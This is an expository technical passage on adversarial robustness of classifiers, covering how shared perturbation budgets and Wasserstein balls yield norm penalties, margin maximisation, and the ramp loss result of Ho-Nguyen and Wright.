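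Ordinary logistic regression does not have this problem. Feng and Paudice cite Wu and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that the loss eventually decreases at every step and that a step size proportional to $T$ reduces it to about $1/T^2$. The counterexample needs a dimension that grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so it rules out a guarantee for all datasets but does not show that typical datasets behave this badly.

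Other update rules avoid the logarithmic rates. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, divide each step by the current loss. Ordinary steps shrink with the loss, so the weights grow only logarithmically. Dividing by the loss keeps the steps roughly the same length, so the weights grow in proportion to $T$ and the mixed-norm margin comes within order $(\log n)/T$ of its maximum. Nesterov acceleration, which carries momentum over from earlier steps, reduces this gap to order $(\log n)/T^2$. These are also the best known rates for ordinary training, so adversarial training of a linear classifier on separable data need not be slower.

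Wang and colleagues also derive their rates from a game, but in theirs the trained weights are a running sum of all the defender's moves. The adversary responds to this sum, so a single move cannot reverse the classifier as a full best response can.

The fast rates hold only for certain norms and radii. The norms are the $l_s$ norms, $\big(\sum_j|\delta_j|^s\big)^{1/s}$, which include l2 at $s=2$ and approach l-infinity as $s$ grows. Both rates hold for $1 < s \le 2$. For larger finite $s$, the accelerated method has rate $(\log n)/T$, and the analysis does not cover l-infinity. The accelerated method also requires the radius to be at most a third of the margin, measured in the adversary's norm, of the classifier that ordinary training would find. For the two points and a large $s$, that margin is about 0.417, so the largest permitted radius is about 0.14. At this radius, the accelerated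 method converges to the mixed-norm direction, whose l-infinity margin of about 0.44 is below the maximum of 0.5.

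## One perturbation budget shared by the whole dataset

If each training point has its own fixed perturbation radius, an adversary can move all of them at once. If the points share one budget, the adversary has to choose which to move. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the adversary's best choice raises the loss by the budget times the dual norm of the weights. Minimising this worst-case loss is nearly the same as training a soft-margin support vector machine. The results below concern the weights that minimise the worst-case loss, whichever algorithm finds them.

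### The soft-margin support vector machine

On separable data, the hard-margin support vector machine finds the weights with the smallest $\|w\|_*$ that give every point a score margin of at least 1. The smallest score margin is then exactly 1, so the input margin is $1/\|w\|_*$, the largest any linear classifier can achieve.

If the data are not separable, no weights satisfy these constraints. The soft-margin version gives each point a slack $\xi_i\ge0$ and asks only for $y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i$. It then minimises the total slack plus a penalty on the weights. A slack between 0 and 1 means that the point is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, and a slack above 1 means that the classifier gets the point wrong. The smallest slack that satisfies the constraint is $\max\{0,1-y_i f(x_i)\}$, which is the hinge loss, so the problem becomes

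$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\}+c\,\|w\|_* .$$

The usual soft-margin SVM penalises $\|w\|_2^2$ instead of the norm. With l2 perturbations, the two penalties give the same classifiers at different settings of $c$. At a non-zero solution, the gradient of $c\|w\|_2$ is $c\,w/\|w\|_2$ and the gradient of $c'\|w\|_2^2$ is $2c'w$, so they agree when $c'=c/(2\|w\|_2)$. This conversion depends on the solution, so it differs from one dataset to another.

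### Why a shared budget becomes a penalty

Suppose that the adversary may move the training points by a total distance of at most $c$. Xu and colleagues proved that, on non-separable data,

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1-y_i f(x_i+\delta_i)\}=\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\}+c\,\|w\|_* .$$

The equation holds for all weights and intercepts, so both sides also have the same minimiser.

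One half of the proof shows that the adversary can add at least $c\|w\|_*$ to the total hinge loss. Since the data are not separable, every linear classifier misclassifies at least one training point. That point has a negative score margin, so its hinge loss rises by one unit for each unit of score margin it loses. The adversary uses the whole budget to move this point in the worst direction, which lowers its score margin by $c\|w\|_*$ and raises its loss by the same amount, while the other losses stay the same.

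No division of the budget does better. If the adversary moves point $i$ by a distance $c_i$, the score margin there falls by at most $c_i\|w\|_*$. The hinge loss never changes faster than the score margin, so the loss at that point rises by at most $c_i\|w\|_*$. The total loss over all points therefore rises by at most $c\|w\|_*$.

For example, suppose three points on a line lie at $-3$, $3$ and $4$, with labels $-1$, $+1$ and $-1$, and the classifier has $w=1$ and $b=0$. The score margins are 3, 3 and $-4$, and the total hinge loss is 5, all of it from the third point. With a budget of 1, the adversary can move the third point to 5 and raise the loss to 6. If it uses half the budget on the second point instead, that half adds no loss, because the point's score margin only falls to 2.5, where the hinge loss is still zero.

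Only the first half uses the assumption that the data are non-separable, and this assumption is stronger than necessary for any single classifier. The equation holds for given weights whenever at least one point has a score margin of at most 1. Non-separability guarantees such a point for every choice of weights.

The theorem also covers other ways of sharing a budget. Xu and colleagues allow any set of perturbations that lets the adversary use the whole budget on one point and never lets it exceed the shared total. One example is the limit $\sum_i\sqrt{c\,\|\delta_i\|}\le c$, under which an adversary that perturbs two points equally can move them a combined distance of only $c/2$. The penalty is still $c\|w\|_*$, because using the whole budget on one point is already optimal.

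If each of the $n$ points has its own radius of $c$, the points can move by a total of $nc$, and the loss can increase by as much as $nc\|w\|_*$. With 1,000 training points, the effective penalty can be a thousand times larger than under a shared budget of $c$. Xu and colleagues use this difference to explain why, as Trafalis and Gilbert had observed, ordinary norm-regularised classifiers often do better than classifiers trained against separate radii when the disturbance behaves like neutral noise.

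### Moving probability instead of whole points

If we remove the third point from the example, the data become separable and the equation no longer holds. Both remaining points have score margin 3, and a budget of 1 cannot bring either below 2, so the worst-case hinge loss is 0. The formula gives 1.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recover the formula by letting the adversary move probability, with no requirement to keep a point's probability together. Their limit is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, so the average transport cost is at most $\rho$, and a shared total of $c$ over $n$ points corresponds to $\rho=c/n$. Suppose that labels cannot change and that inputs can move anywhere in space. For the hinge loss, the logistic loss and other convex losses $L$ whose steepest slope is 1, the worst-case expected loss is

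$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i f(x_i)\big)+\rho\,\|w\|_*$$

on every dataset, separable or not. For a loss with a different steepest slope, that slope multiplies the second term.

The proof replaces the budget with a price. Suppose that the adversary pays $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost and may move as much as it likes. Starting from $x_i$, its best result net of payment is the largest value of $L(y_i f(x))-\lambda\|x-x_i\|$. Any distribution in the ball has transport cost at most $\rho$, so its expected loss is at most $\lambda\rho$ plus the average of these net results. This bound holds for every price, and a duality theorem for linear programs over distributions shows that the best price makes it exact:

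$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(yf(x))\big]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_x\big[L(y_i f(x))-\lambda\|x-x_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

Moving a point a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $t\|w\|_*$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda t$. If $\lambda\ge\|w\|_*$, the increase in loss never exceeds the penalty, so the inner supremum is the present loss $L(y_i f(x_i))$. If $\lambda<\|w\|_*$, the supremum is infinite, because the slope of the loss reaches or approaches 1 as the score margin falls, and beyond some distance the loss grows faster than the penalty. The best choice is therefore $\lambda=\|w\|_*$, which gives the formula.

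An adversary can move probability to the steep part of the loss even if no training point starts there. Probability moved from a point with a large score margin must first cross a stretch where the loss does not rise. That stretch has a fixed length, so it is a negligible part of the total distance if the probability moves far enough.

In the example of the two separable points, each point has probability 1/2, so the shared total of 1 becomes an average budget of $\rho=0.5$. If the adversary takes a share $m$ of the total probability from one point, it can move that share a distance of $0.5/m$. The hinge loss stays at zero for the first two units of distance, so the loss at the destination is $0.5/m-2$. Weighting this by $m$ gives an expected loss of $0.5-2m$.

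| Share of probability moved | Distance | Hinge loss at the destination | Expected hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one whole point) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 48 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 498 | 0.498 |

The expected loss approaches $\rho\|w\|_*=0.5$ but never reaches it, so no single distribution is the worst. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a displacement of 500 is an unrealistic model of an attack or of measurement error when the data lie at 3 and $-3$, but the exact penalty on separable data depends on such displacements.

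Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also show that the worst case over the Wasserstein ball is always at least as bad as the worst case over whole-point moves with the same average budget. The two are equal if, for every choice of weights, some training point lies where the loss has its steepest slope. For the hinge loss, this condition amounts to non-separability, as in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. The logistic loss never satisfies it, because its slope approaches its maximum of 1 but never reaches it. For a single misclassified point with score margin $-1$, weight 1 and a budget of 1, moving the whole point raises the logistic loss from 1.31 to 2.13, while the penalty formula gives 2.31.

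The worst case over the Wasserstein ball is easier to compute than the whole-point worst case, even though it allows a stronger adversary. With the usual norms, standard convex optimisation can find the Wasserstein worst case for any dataset. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues knew of no efficient method for the whole-point problem when no point lies on the steepest part of the loss.

Real inputs often have a limited range, which limits how far probability can move. If the two points must stay between $-5$ and $5$, probability can move at most 8 units, so each unit of transport adds at most $6/8$ of a unit of loss. The worst-case hinge loss falls from 0.5 to 0.375. For limited ranges, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derived a convex program to replace the simple norm penalty and applied it to ten images of handwritten digits, with pixel values restricted to their valid range. In the resulting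 worst-case distributions, every image moved as a whole.

### When the penalty finds the largest margin

The quantity $1/\|w\|_*$ is the distance from the boundary to the points where the score margin is 1. A norm penalty is smaller when this distance is larger, and the hinge loss is positive for every training point that lies within this distance of the boundary or on the wrong side. The distance equals the dataset's input margin only if the smallest score margin is exactly 1.

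On separable data and with a small enough budget, minimising the penalised hinge loss gives exactly the hard-margin classifier. Let $\gamma$ be the largest input margin that any linear classifier attains. Every classifier has some point with a score margin of at most $\gamma\|w\|_*$, so its penalised loss is at least

$$\max\{0,\,1-\gamma\|w\|_*\}+c\,\|w\|_* .$$

If $c<\gamma$, this bound is lowest at $\|w\|_*=1/\gamma$, where it equals $c/\gamma$. Only a classifier with that norm and zero hinge loss attains this minimum, and such a classifier has input margin $\gamma$. The condition $c<\gamma$ means that the whole budget is too small to move any single training point across the hard-margin boundary.

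With a larger budget, the penalty can favour a classifier that misclassifies some points, even when the data are separable. Suppose there are ten points at $-3$ with label $-1$, ten at $3$ with label $+1$, and one at $-2$ with label $+1$. The hard-margin boundary is at $-2.5$, with input margin 0.5 and weight 2. A classifier with its boundary at 0 and weight $1/3$ gives the first twenty points a score margin of 1 and an input margin of 3, but misclassifies the last point, with a hinge loss of $5/3$. The penalised losses are $2c$ for the hard-margin classifier and $5/3+c/3$ for the second. The hard-margin classifier is the best of all linear classifiers for $c$ below 1, and the second is the best for $c$ between 1 and 55. As $c$ passes 1, the dataset's input margin falls from 0.5 to 0, although twenty of the twenty-one points are now six times as far from the boundary as the closest points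 were before.

The whole-point adversary gives a different result on separable data. If a classifier has input margin $\gamma_w>c$, scaling its weights up to $\|w\|_*\ge1/(\gamma_w-c)$ reduces its worst-case hinge loss to zero. Every classifier with a margin above $c$ is therefore optimal once its weights are large enough, so minimising the worst-case loss need not maximise the margin. Training with a fixed radius need not maximise it either, for the same reason.

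The two points $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(-1/2,-1/4)$ from the earlier comparison illustrate this, with boundaries through the origin, l-infinity perturbations and $c=0.4$. The weights $(40,20)$ have an l-infinity margin of 0.417 and the weights $(10,0)$ have a margin of 0.5, but both have a worst-case hinge loss of zero under whole-point moves. With the penalty $0.4\,\|w\|_1$, the best weights in the direction of $(40,20)$ are $(1.6,\,0.8)$, with a penalised loss of 0.96. The best in the direction of $(10,0)$ are $(2,0)$, with a penalised loss of 0.8. The penalty therefore selects the classifier with the largest l-infinity margin, which gradient descent with a small fixed radius did not reach.

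The logistic loss is never zero, so it gives the hard-margin classifier only in the limit as $\rho$ shrinks to zero. For a classifier with input margin $\gamma_w$, the average loss is at most $\log(1+e^{-\gamma_w\|w\|_*})$ and at least $1/n$ of that. As $\rho$ shrinks, the best weights grow, and a difference in margin eventually changes the loss by more than the factor of $n$. The direction of the weights therefore approaches the one with the largest margin in the perturbation norm. At any fixed positive $\rho$, points other than those closest to the boundary also affect the solution.

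### The price of changing a label

The results so far assume that the adversary cannot change labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also treat the transport cost

$$\|x-x'\|+\kappa\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

in which changing a label costs $\kappa$ and the last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The same duality argument applies, but at each point the adversary now has a second option. Changing the label turns the score margin $z_i=y_i f(x_i)$ into $-z_i$. For the logistic loss, this raises the loss by exactly $z_i$, and the worst case becomes

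$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[L(z_i)+\max\{0,\,z_i-\kappa\lambda\}\big]\Big\}.$$

At the smallest permitted value of $\lambda$, which is $\|w\|_*$, the extra term is positive only where $z_i/\|w\|_*>\kappa$. For a correctly classified point, $z_i/\|w\|_*$ is the input margin. A finite $\kappa$ therefore changes the worst case only if some point has an input margin above $\kappa$. Otherwise, the worst case gives the ordinary norm penalty.

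The extra term discourages large margins. Changing a label raises the loss more when the input is far on the correct side of the boundary, because the classifier then confidently predicts the original label. For the two points at $3$ and $-3$, with $w=1$, $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the budget lets the adversary change half the labels. The worst-case logistic loss is 1.55, compared with 0.55 when labels cannot change. The best weight for a boundary at the origin falls from about 0.54 to 0, because labels carry no information about the class once half of them may be wrong.

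Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object to an infinite $\kappa$ because of errors in the training data. An infinite $\kappa$ is the natural choice against an attacker who alters inputs after training, because that attacker has no access to the labels.

### Squaring the distance

The norm penalty also depends on how the cost grows with distance. Suppose the cost is the squared distance and $\rho$ now limits the root-mean-square distance, so that the average squared distance is at most $\rho^2$. The table gives the worst-case loss under both costs for the two points at $3$ and $-3$, with $w=1$ and a budget of 0.5. The squared hinge loss is $\max\{0,1-z\}^2$.

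| Loss | Average distance at most 0.5 | Root-mean-square distance at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Squared hinge | no upper limit | 0.25 |

When the loss and the cost grow at the same rate, moving a vanishing share of the probability ever further is still an effective attack, and the worst case has a simple form. If the loss grows faster than the cost, this attack can increase the expected loss without limit. If the cost grows faster, the adversary does best by moving probability a finite distance. For the hinge loss with the squared cost, that distance is 4, and the budget allows the adversary to move 1/64 of the probability that far.

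*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) gives conditions under which the worst-case loss is exactly the average loss plus a penalty. When the cost is the plain distance, the loss must rise from each training point at no more than some rate per unit of cost, and it must come arbitrarily close to that rate at a point whose distance is at least the budget. The penalty is then the budget times that rate, which is $\|w\|_*$ for the hinge and logistic losses.

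The second condition can fail for a loss with an upper limit. Chu and colleagues give the hard sigmoid as one example. It rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from $-1$ to $1$ and is flat elsewhere. If the only data point is at the origin and $\|w\|_*=1$, a budget up to 1 adds half the budget to the expected loss. Any larger budget adds 1/2, and larger weights then no longer increase the worst-case expected loss.

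For a squared cost, Chu and colleagues treat losses that are themselves squares. Their result for the squared hinge loss is

$$\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\}^2}\;+\;\rho\,\|w\|_*\Bigg)^2 .$$

Minimising this is the same as minimising the expression inside the brackets, which adds a norm penalty to the square root of the average loss. The upper bound comes from the triangle inequality for root-mean-square averages. If the average loss is positive, the adversary attains the bound by moving every point a distance proportional to its hinge loss, so the worst-classified points move furthest. The adversary doesn't need to split any point's probability between locations.

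With the plain hinge loss and a squared cost, the penalty on the weight norm depends on how many points have score margins of at most 1. If all of them do, the adversary does best by moving every point by $\rho$, and the loss rises by $\rho\|w\|_*$ as before. If only a share $p$ of them do and the rest have margins far above 1, a small budget raises the loss by $\sqrt p\,\rho\,\|w\|_*$.

If every score margin exceeds 1 and the smallest is $m$, a small budget adds

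$$\frac{\rho^2\,\|w\|_*^2}{4(m-1)} .$$

This expression decreases as $m$ grows. A classifier with input margin $\gamma_w$ has $m=\gamma_w\|w\|_*$, and its worst-case loss is lowest, at $\rho^2/\gamma_w^2$, when its weights are scaled so that $\|w\|_*=2/\gamma_w$. Among these classifiers, the one with the largest input margin has the lowest worst-case loss, and for $\rho$ below $\gamma/\sqrt n$ no other linear classifier does better. The squared cost no longer gives an exact norm penalty here, but it leads to the same maximum-margin direction, with weights twice as long as those of the hard-margin machine.

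### Choosing the norm from data or from an earlier model

The norm on the inputs determines the norm in the penalty. An l-infinity cost, for example, gives the l1 penalty, which tends to set some weights to zero. In regression, Chu and colleagues consider costs that are infinite for any change to certain coordinates. The adversary cannot change those coordinates, so their weights drop out of the penalty. The same holds for classification, because the penalty is the largest change in the score per unit of cost.

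Xu and colleagues suggest using the variation in the data to choose the norm and the budget $c$. One of their proposals is to split the training set in half and treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other. One can then choose the norm based on the direction of the differences between the halves, and $c$ based on their total size.

Suppose that such a comparison shows a typical disturbance of $\sigma_j$ in coordinate $j$. A matching cost charges less for movement in the noisier coordinates:

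$$\sqrt{\sum_j(\delta_j/\sigma_j)^2},\qquad\text{with penalty}\qquad\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2w_j^2}.$$

The penalty is now larger for weights on noisy coordinates. Dividing each coordinate by $\sigma_j$ before training and then using an ordinary l2 penalty gives the same classifier. Xu and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why rescaling all features to a similar variance often improves performance on new data.

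The choice of cost changes which classifier has the largest margin. In the two-point dataset with boundaries through the origin, the direction $(2,1)$ has the largest l2 margin. If the second coordinate is twice as noisy as the first, the rescaled points are $(1/2,1/4)$ and $(-1/2,-1/8)$, and the direction $(8,1)$ has the largest margin in the new distance.

More generally, a cost of $\sqrt{\delta^\top A\,\delta}$, with $A$ positive definite, gives the penalty $\sqrt{w^\top A^{-1}w}$. The matrix can also represent disturbances that tend to affect several coordinates together. For squared costs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit Blanchet and colleagues with a systematic method for selecting the underlying distance. The exponent still matters when the distance is learned, because under the squared cost the squared hinge loss keeps an exact norm penalty in the form given above, and the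 plain hinge loss does not.

An earlier model can also shape the cost. Suppose that a classifier trained on related data has weights $v$, and that we trust its scores. We can make any movement that changes $v\cdot x$ infinitely expensive and charge l2 distance for the rest. The adversary can then exploit only the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to $v$, and the penalty becomes

$$\min_k\ \|w-kv\|_2 .$$

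An ordinary norm penalty pulls the weights towards zero, whereas this one pulls them towards the line through $v$ and leaves every multiple of $v$ free of charge. With a finite surcharge $h$, so that the squared cost of a movement is $\|\delta\|_2^2+h(v\cdot\delta)^2/\|v\|_2^2$, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\|w_\perp\|_2^2+\frac{\|w_\parallel\|_2^2}{1+h}},$$

where $w_\parallel$ is the part of $w$ along $v$ and $w_\perp$ is the rest. Setting $h=0$ gives the ordinary l2 penalty, and a very large $h$ gives almost complete trust in the earlier model.

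Trust in the earlier model can lead to optimal weights that do not maximise the Euclidean margin. If $v=(1,1)$ in the two-point dataset and $h$ is infinite, the weights $(4/3,\,4/3)$ have no hinge loss and no penalty, so they are optimal for every budget. Their Euclidean margin is 0.530, below the maximum of 0.559. The largest-margin direction, $(2,1)$, has a positive penalty because it depends on the difference between the two coordinates, which the earlier model does not use.

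## Counting errors under a transport budget, for any family of classifiers

Moving a tiny amount of probability a very long way can be effective under the hinge loss but not under the 0-1 loss. Under the 0-1 loss, an input counts as one error however far across the boundary it lies. The adversary therefore moves probability only as far as the nearest misclassified point, and the worst case depends on the distances from the data to the boundary.

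Ho-Nguyen and Wright look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate over a Wasserstein ball:

$$\min_w\ \sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\ Q\big[\,y f_w(x)\le 0\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is the data distribution, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\rho$ limits the average transport cost. The classifiers $f_w$ can form any family, linear or not, because the results for counting errors require only distances. The norm penalty for the hinge and logistic losses, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) also describes, requires a weight vector.

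### The adversary's knapsack

Let $p_i$ be the probability at data point $i$, and let $d_i$ be the point's distance to misclassification, the lowest cost of moving it into error. Suppose, as in the proof for the hinge loss, that the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. Moving one unit of probability from point $i$ into error gains 1 and costs $\lambda d_i$, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda d_i<1$. The best net result per unit of probability is $\max\{0,1-\lambda d_i\}$, and the best price gives the worst-case error exactly:

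$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\sum_i p_i\max\{0,\,1-\lambda d_i\}\Big\}.$$

For a finite dataset, linear programming duality turns this into a problem about how much probability $v_i$ to move from each point:

$$\max_v\ \sum_i v_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le v_i\le p_i,\quad \sum_i d_i v_i\le\rho .$$

This is a knapsack problem in which the adversary can take fractions of items. Each unit of probability adds the same amount to the error, so the best strategy is to start with the points that need the least transport. Misclassified points need none. The adversary then moves the probability at the correctly classified point nearest the boundary, followed by the next nearest, until the budget runs out.

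### Small budgets and the generalised margin

Let $E_w$ be the share of the data that classifier $w$ gets wrong without an adversary, and let $\gamma_w$ be the smallest $d_i$ among the points that it gets right. If $w$ separates the data, $\gamma_w$ is the dataset's input margin. If not, the input margin is zero, but $\gamma_w$ is still positive because it leaves out the misclassified points. When the budget is too small to move all the probability at any correctly classified point, the adversary spends all of it on the nearest one, and the worst-case error is

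$$E_w+\frac{\rho}{\gamma_w}.$$

The main theorem of Ho-Nguyen and Wright uses three more quantities. $E^*$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier in the family achieves on the data. The generalised maximum margin $\gamma^*$ is the largest $\gamma_w$ among the classifiers with error rate $E^*$. Finally, $\bar E$ is the smallest total probability above $E^*$ that any set of data points can have, so with $n$ equally weighted points $\bar E-E^*=1/n$. The theorem states that if the data distribution has finite support and

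$$0<\rho<(\bar E-E^*)\,\gamma^*,$$

then the lowest achievable worst-case error is $E^*+\rho/\gamma^*$. A classifier attains it if and only if it has error rate $E^*$ and margin $\gamma^*$. If no classifier in the family reaches $\gamma^*$ exactly, those that come close to it, with error rate $E^*$, also come close to the lowest worst-case error.

The proof compares two groups of classifiers. Those that make more errors than necessary have an error rate of at least $\bar E$ even before the adversary acts. Those with the minimum error rate $E^*$ and a margin near $\gamma^*$ have a worst-case error of about $E^*+\rho/\gamma^*$, which is below $\bar E$ by the condition on $\rho$. A classifier with the lowest worst-case error therefore makes no extra errors on clean data, and among the classifiers with the fewest errors, a larger margin gives a lower worst-case error.

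With equal weights, the condition is $n\rho<\gamma^*$, so the whole budget is too small to move even one data point across the boundary. The penalised hinge loss needed the same condition to give the hard-margin classifier on separable data. The new theorem also covers data that no classifier in the family can separate.

The best linear classifier changes with the budget in the earlier example of 21 points, which has ten negative points at $-3$, ten positive ones at $3$ and another positive one at $-2$. With a total budget $c=21\rho$, the hard-margin boundary at $-2.5$ has a worst case of $2c$ expected errors, until the budget is large enough to misclassify all eleven of the nearest points. The boundary at 0 has a worst case of $1+c/3$. By the theorem, the hard-margin boundary is guaranteed to be best for $c$ below 0.5, and it in fact remains best up to 0.6. With the hinge loss, the change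 came at $c=1$. Above $c=27$, the best linear classifier has zero weight and labels every input $+1$, so it makes ten errors however the points are moved.

If each point instead has its own perturbation radius $r$, every classifier with a margin above $r$ is optimal on separable data, and which one is found depends on the training algorithm. Under the transport budget, only classifiers with the largest margin are optimal for any $\rho$ below the threshold, so any algorithm that finds a global minimum maximises the margin.

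However, the threshold is low. With 10,000 equally weighted points, the average cost must be below one ten-thousandth of the margin, and the adversary then raises the error rate by less than one misclassified point would. The theorem also depends on finite support, because most continuous distributions have probability arbitrarily close to the boundary and so have zero margin.

### Larger budgets and the smallest distances

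Above the threshold, a single close point matters less. Suppose a dataset has four equally weighted points, and classifiers A and B both classify all of them correctly. The points' distances from the nearest error are 1, 1, 1 and 1 for A, and 0.8, 3, 3 and 3 for B. The table gives the worst-case error for different average budgets.

| Budget $\rho$ | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 12.5% |
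| 0.2 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.275 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 100% | 51.7% |

At $\rho=0.1$ the adversary attacks only the nearest point, and A is better because its margin is larger. Against B, the adversary has moved all of the nearest point's probability, 0.25, once the budget reaches $0.25\cdot0.8=0.2$. Moving more costs 3 per unit of probability, so at $\rho=0.5$ the remaining budget of 0.3 moves another 10%, for a total of 35%. The two classifiers have equal error at $\rho=0.275$, slightly above the theorem's threshold of $1/4$.

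With a fixed radius for each point, neither classifier has any robust error at $r=0.5$. At $r=0.9$, A has none and B has 25%. At $r=1$, A has 100% and B still has 25%.

The quantity that replaces the margin at larger budgets is the conditional value-at-risk of the distance, a measure that stochastic optimisation uses to give bad outcomes more weight. For a share $\alpha$, it is the average distance over the share $\alpha$ of the probability that lies closest to an error:

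$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w)=\sup_{t>0}\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\min\{0,\,d-t\}\big]\Big\}.$$

Multiplying $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w)$ by $\alpha$ gives the cost of moving all that probability into error. For any $\alpha$ below 1, the worst-case error of $w$ is therefore at most $\alpha$ exactly when $\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w)\ge\rho$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright credit Xie with this equivalence for discrete data and extend it to arbitrary distributions.

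They then prove that the two optimisation problems have the same solutions. Let the budget $\rho$ be $\alpha$ times the largest conditional value-at-risk in the family at a share $\alpha$ below 1. If $\rho$ is positive and finite, the lowest worst-case error is $\alpha$, and the classifiers that attain it are those with the largest conditional value-at-risk at $\alpha$. In the example, a budget of 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha=0.35$. The closest 35% of the probability has an average distance of $0.5/0.35\approx1.43$ for B and 1 for A.

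The budget determines how much of the data influences the choice of classifier. On separable data, the measure equals the ordinary margin when the share is no larger than one point's weight, and it approaches the average distance as the share approaches the whole dataset. Ho-Nguyen and Wright explain that researchers seldom maximise the average distance directly, because Fawzi and colleagues found that a lower error rate goes with a lower average distance.

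### Raising the distance to a power

If the cost is the distance to the power $q$, every $d_i$ becomes $d_i^q$. Let $\rho^q$ be the limit on the average cost, so that $\rho$ remains comparable to a distance. For small budgets the worst-case error is then $E_w+(\rho/\gamma_w)^q$. Raising positive numbers to a power doesn't change their order, so the classifier with the largest $\gamma_w$ is still the best.

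At larger budgets the adversary can move several points, and the power changes their total cost. With the squared distance and $\rho=0.5$, the worst-case errors in the four-point example are 25% for A and 26% for B, compared with 50% and 35% with the plain distance. Minimising the worst-case error with a power of the distance can even select a classifier that would never be selected with the plain distance. Suppose classifier D has distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.4 and 1.4. With the plain distance, A has a lower worst-case error than D at every budget below 1. With the squared distance and $\rho=0.97$, D has the lower error, 91.6% against 94.1% for A, because the high cost of moving the two distant points more than offsets the low cost of moving the two close ones.

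A higher power also raises the threshold. With $n$ equally weighted points, the theorem requires $\rho<\gamma^*n^{-1/q}$. For 10,000 points, the threshold is $\gamma^*/10{,}000$ at $q=1$, $\gamma^*/100$ at $q=2$ and $\gamma^*/10$ at $q=4$. As $q$ grows, the threshold approaches $\gamma^*$ and the problem approaches the one with a fixed radius for each point. The preference for the largest margin then becomes negligible. On separable data, with $q=100$ and a budget of half the largest margin, the classifier with that margin and one with a margin 10% smaller both have worst-case errors below $10^{-25}$.

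### Linear classifiers and the ramp loss

For a linear classifier, the distance $d_i$ is $\max\{0,y_i f(x_i)\}/\|w\|_*$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright substitute this into the formula with the price $\lambda$ and rescale the weights so that $\|w\|_*=\lambda$, which does not move the boundary. The minimisation over classifiers and prices becomes a minimisation over weights alone:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \Big\{\rho\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i p_i\,R\big(y_i f(x_i)\big)\Big\},\qquad R(z)=\min\big\{1,\ \max\{0,1-z\}\big\}.$$

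The function $R$ is the ramp loss, which equals the hinge loss for correctly classified points and stays at 1 for misclassified ones. The length of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, now acts as the adversary's penalty per unit of distance. The adversary gains from moving a point only if the point lies within $1/\|w\|_*$ of the boundary, which means that its score margin is below 1.

The cap explains the earlier change at $c=0.6$ in the example of 21 points. With the boundary at 0 and weight $1/3$, the misplaced point at $-2$ has a hinge loss of $5/3$ and a ramp loss of 1. If it were at $-30$, its hinge loss would be 11 and its ramp loss would still be 1. Outliers therefore have less influence under the ramp loss, which other researchers had already used for this reason.

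However, the ramp loss is not convex. Mixed-integer programming can find the global minimum, but only for training sets of limited size. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smooth the corners of the loss, replace the l2 norm penalty with its square, and use standard descent methods, which may stop at a local minimum.

They tested how often this happens on random points in ten dimensions, labelled by the sign of the first coordinate. Twenty random starts led to eight different solutions with 100 training points, six with 300, two with 1,000 and three with 3,000. With 10,000 points or more, every start led to the same solution. In a later test on three other distributions, with 5 to 40 dimensions, the number of points needed for a single solution grew roughly in proportion to the dimension.

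They also flipped the labels of randomly chosen training points and measured the angle between the learned boundary and the true one. The table shows their average sines of this angle, converted to degrees, for 10,000 points in ten dimensions.

| Labels flipped | Angle with ramp loss | Angle with hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0° | 4.0° |
| 20% | 2.7° | 5.7° |
| 30% | 3.4° | 7.0° |
| 40% | 6.7° | 11.1° |

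In another test, 10% of the points were moved far onto the negative side and labelled positive. The true boundary would misclassify those 1,000 points. The ramp loss gave 1,111 errors and the hinge loss 1,560.

Their later experiments altered up to about 15% of the training data and measured robustness on 100,000 clean test points. As the share of altered points grew, the test error of the hinge loss rose sharply, while that of the ramp loss stayed much more stable. The conditional value-at-risk of the distance was at least as high for the ramp loss at every share $\alpha$. The problems are synthetic and low-dimensional, and they mostly test resistance to corrupted training labels. The model's transport cost forbids label changes, so this resistance comes from the cap on the loss rather than from the model's adversary.

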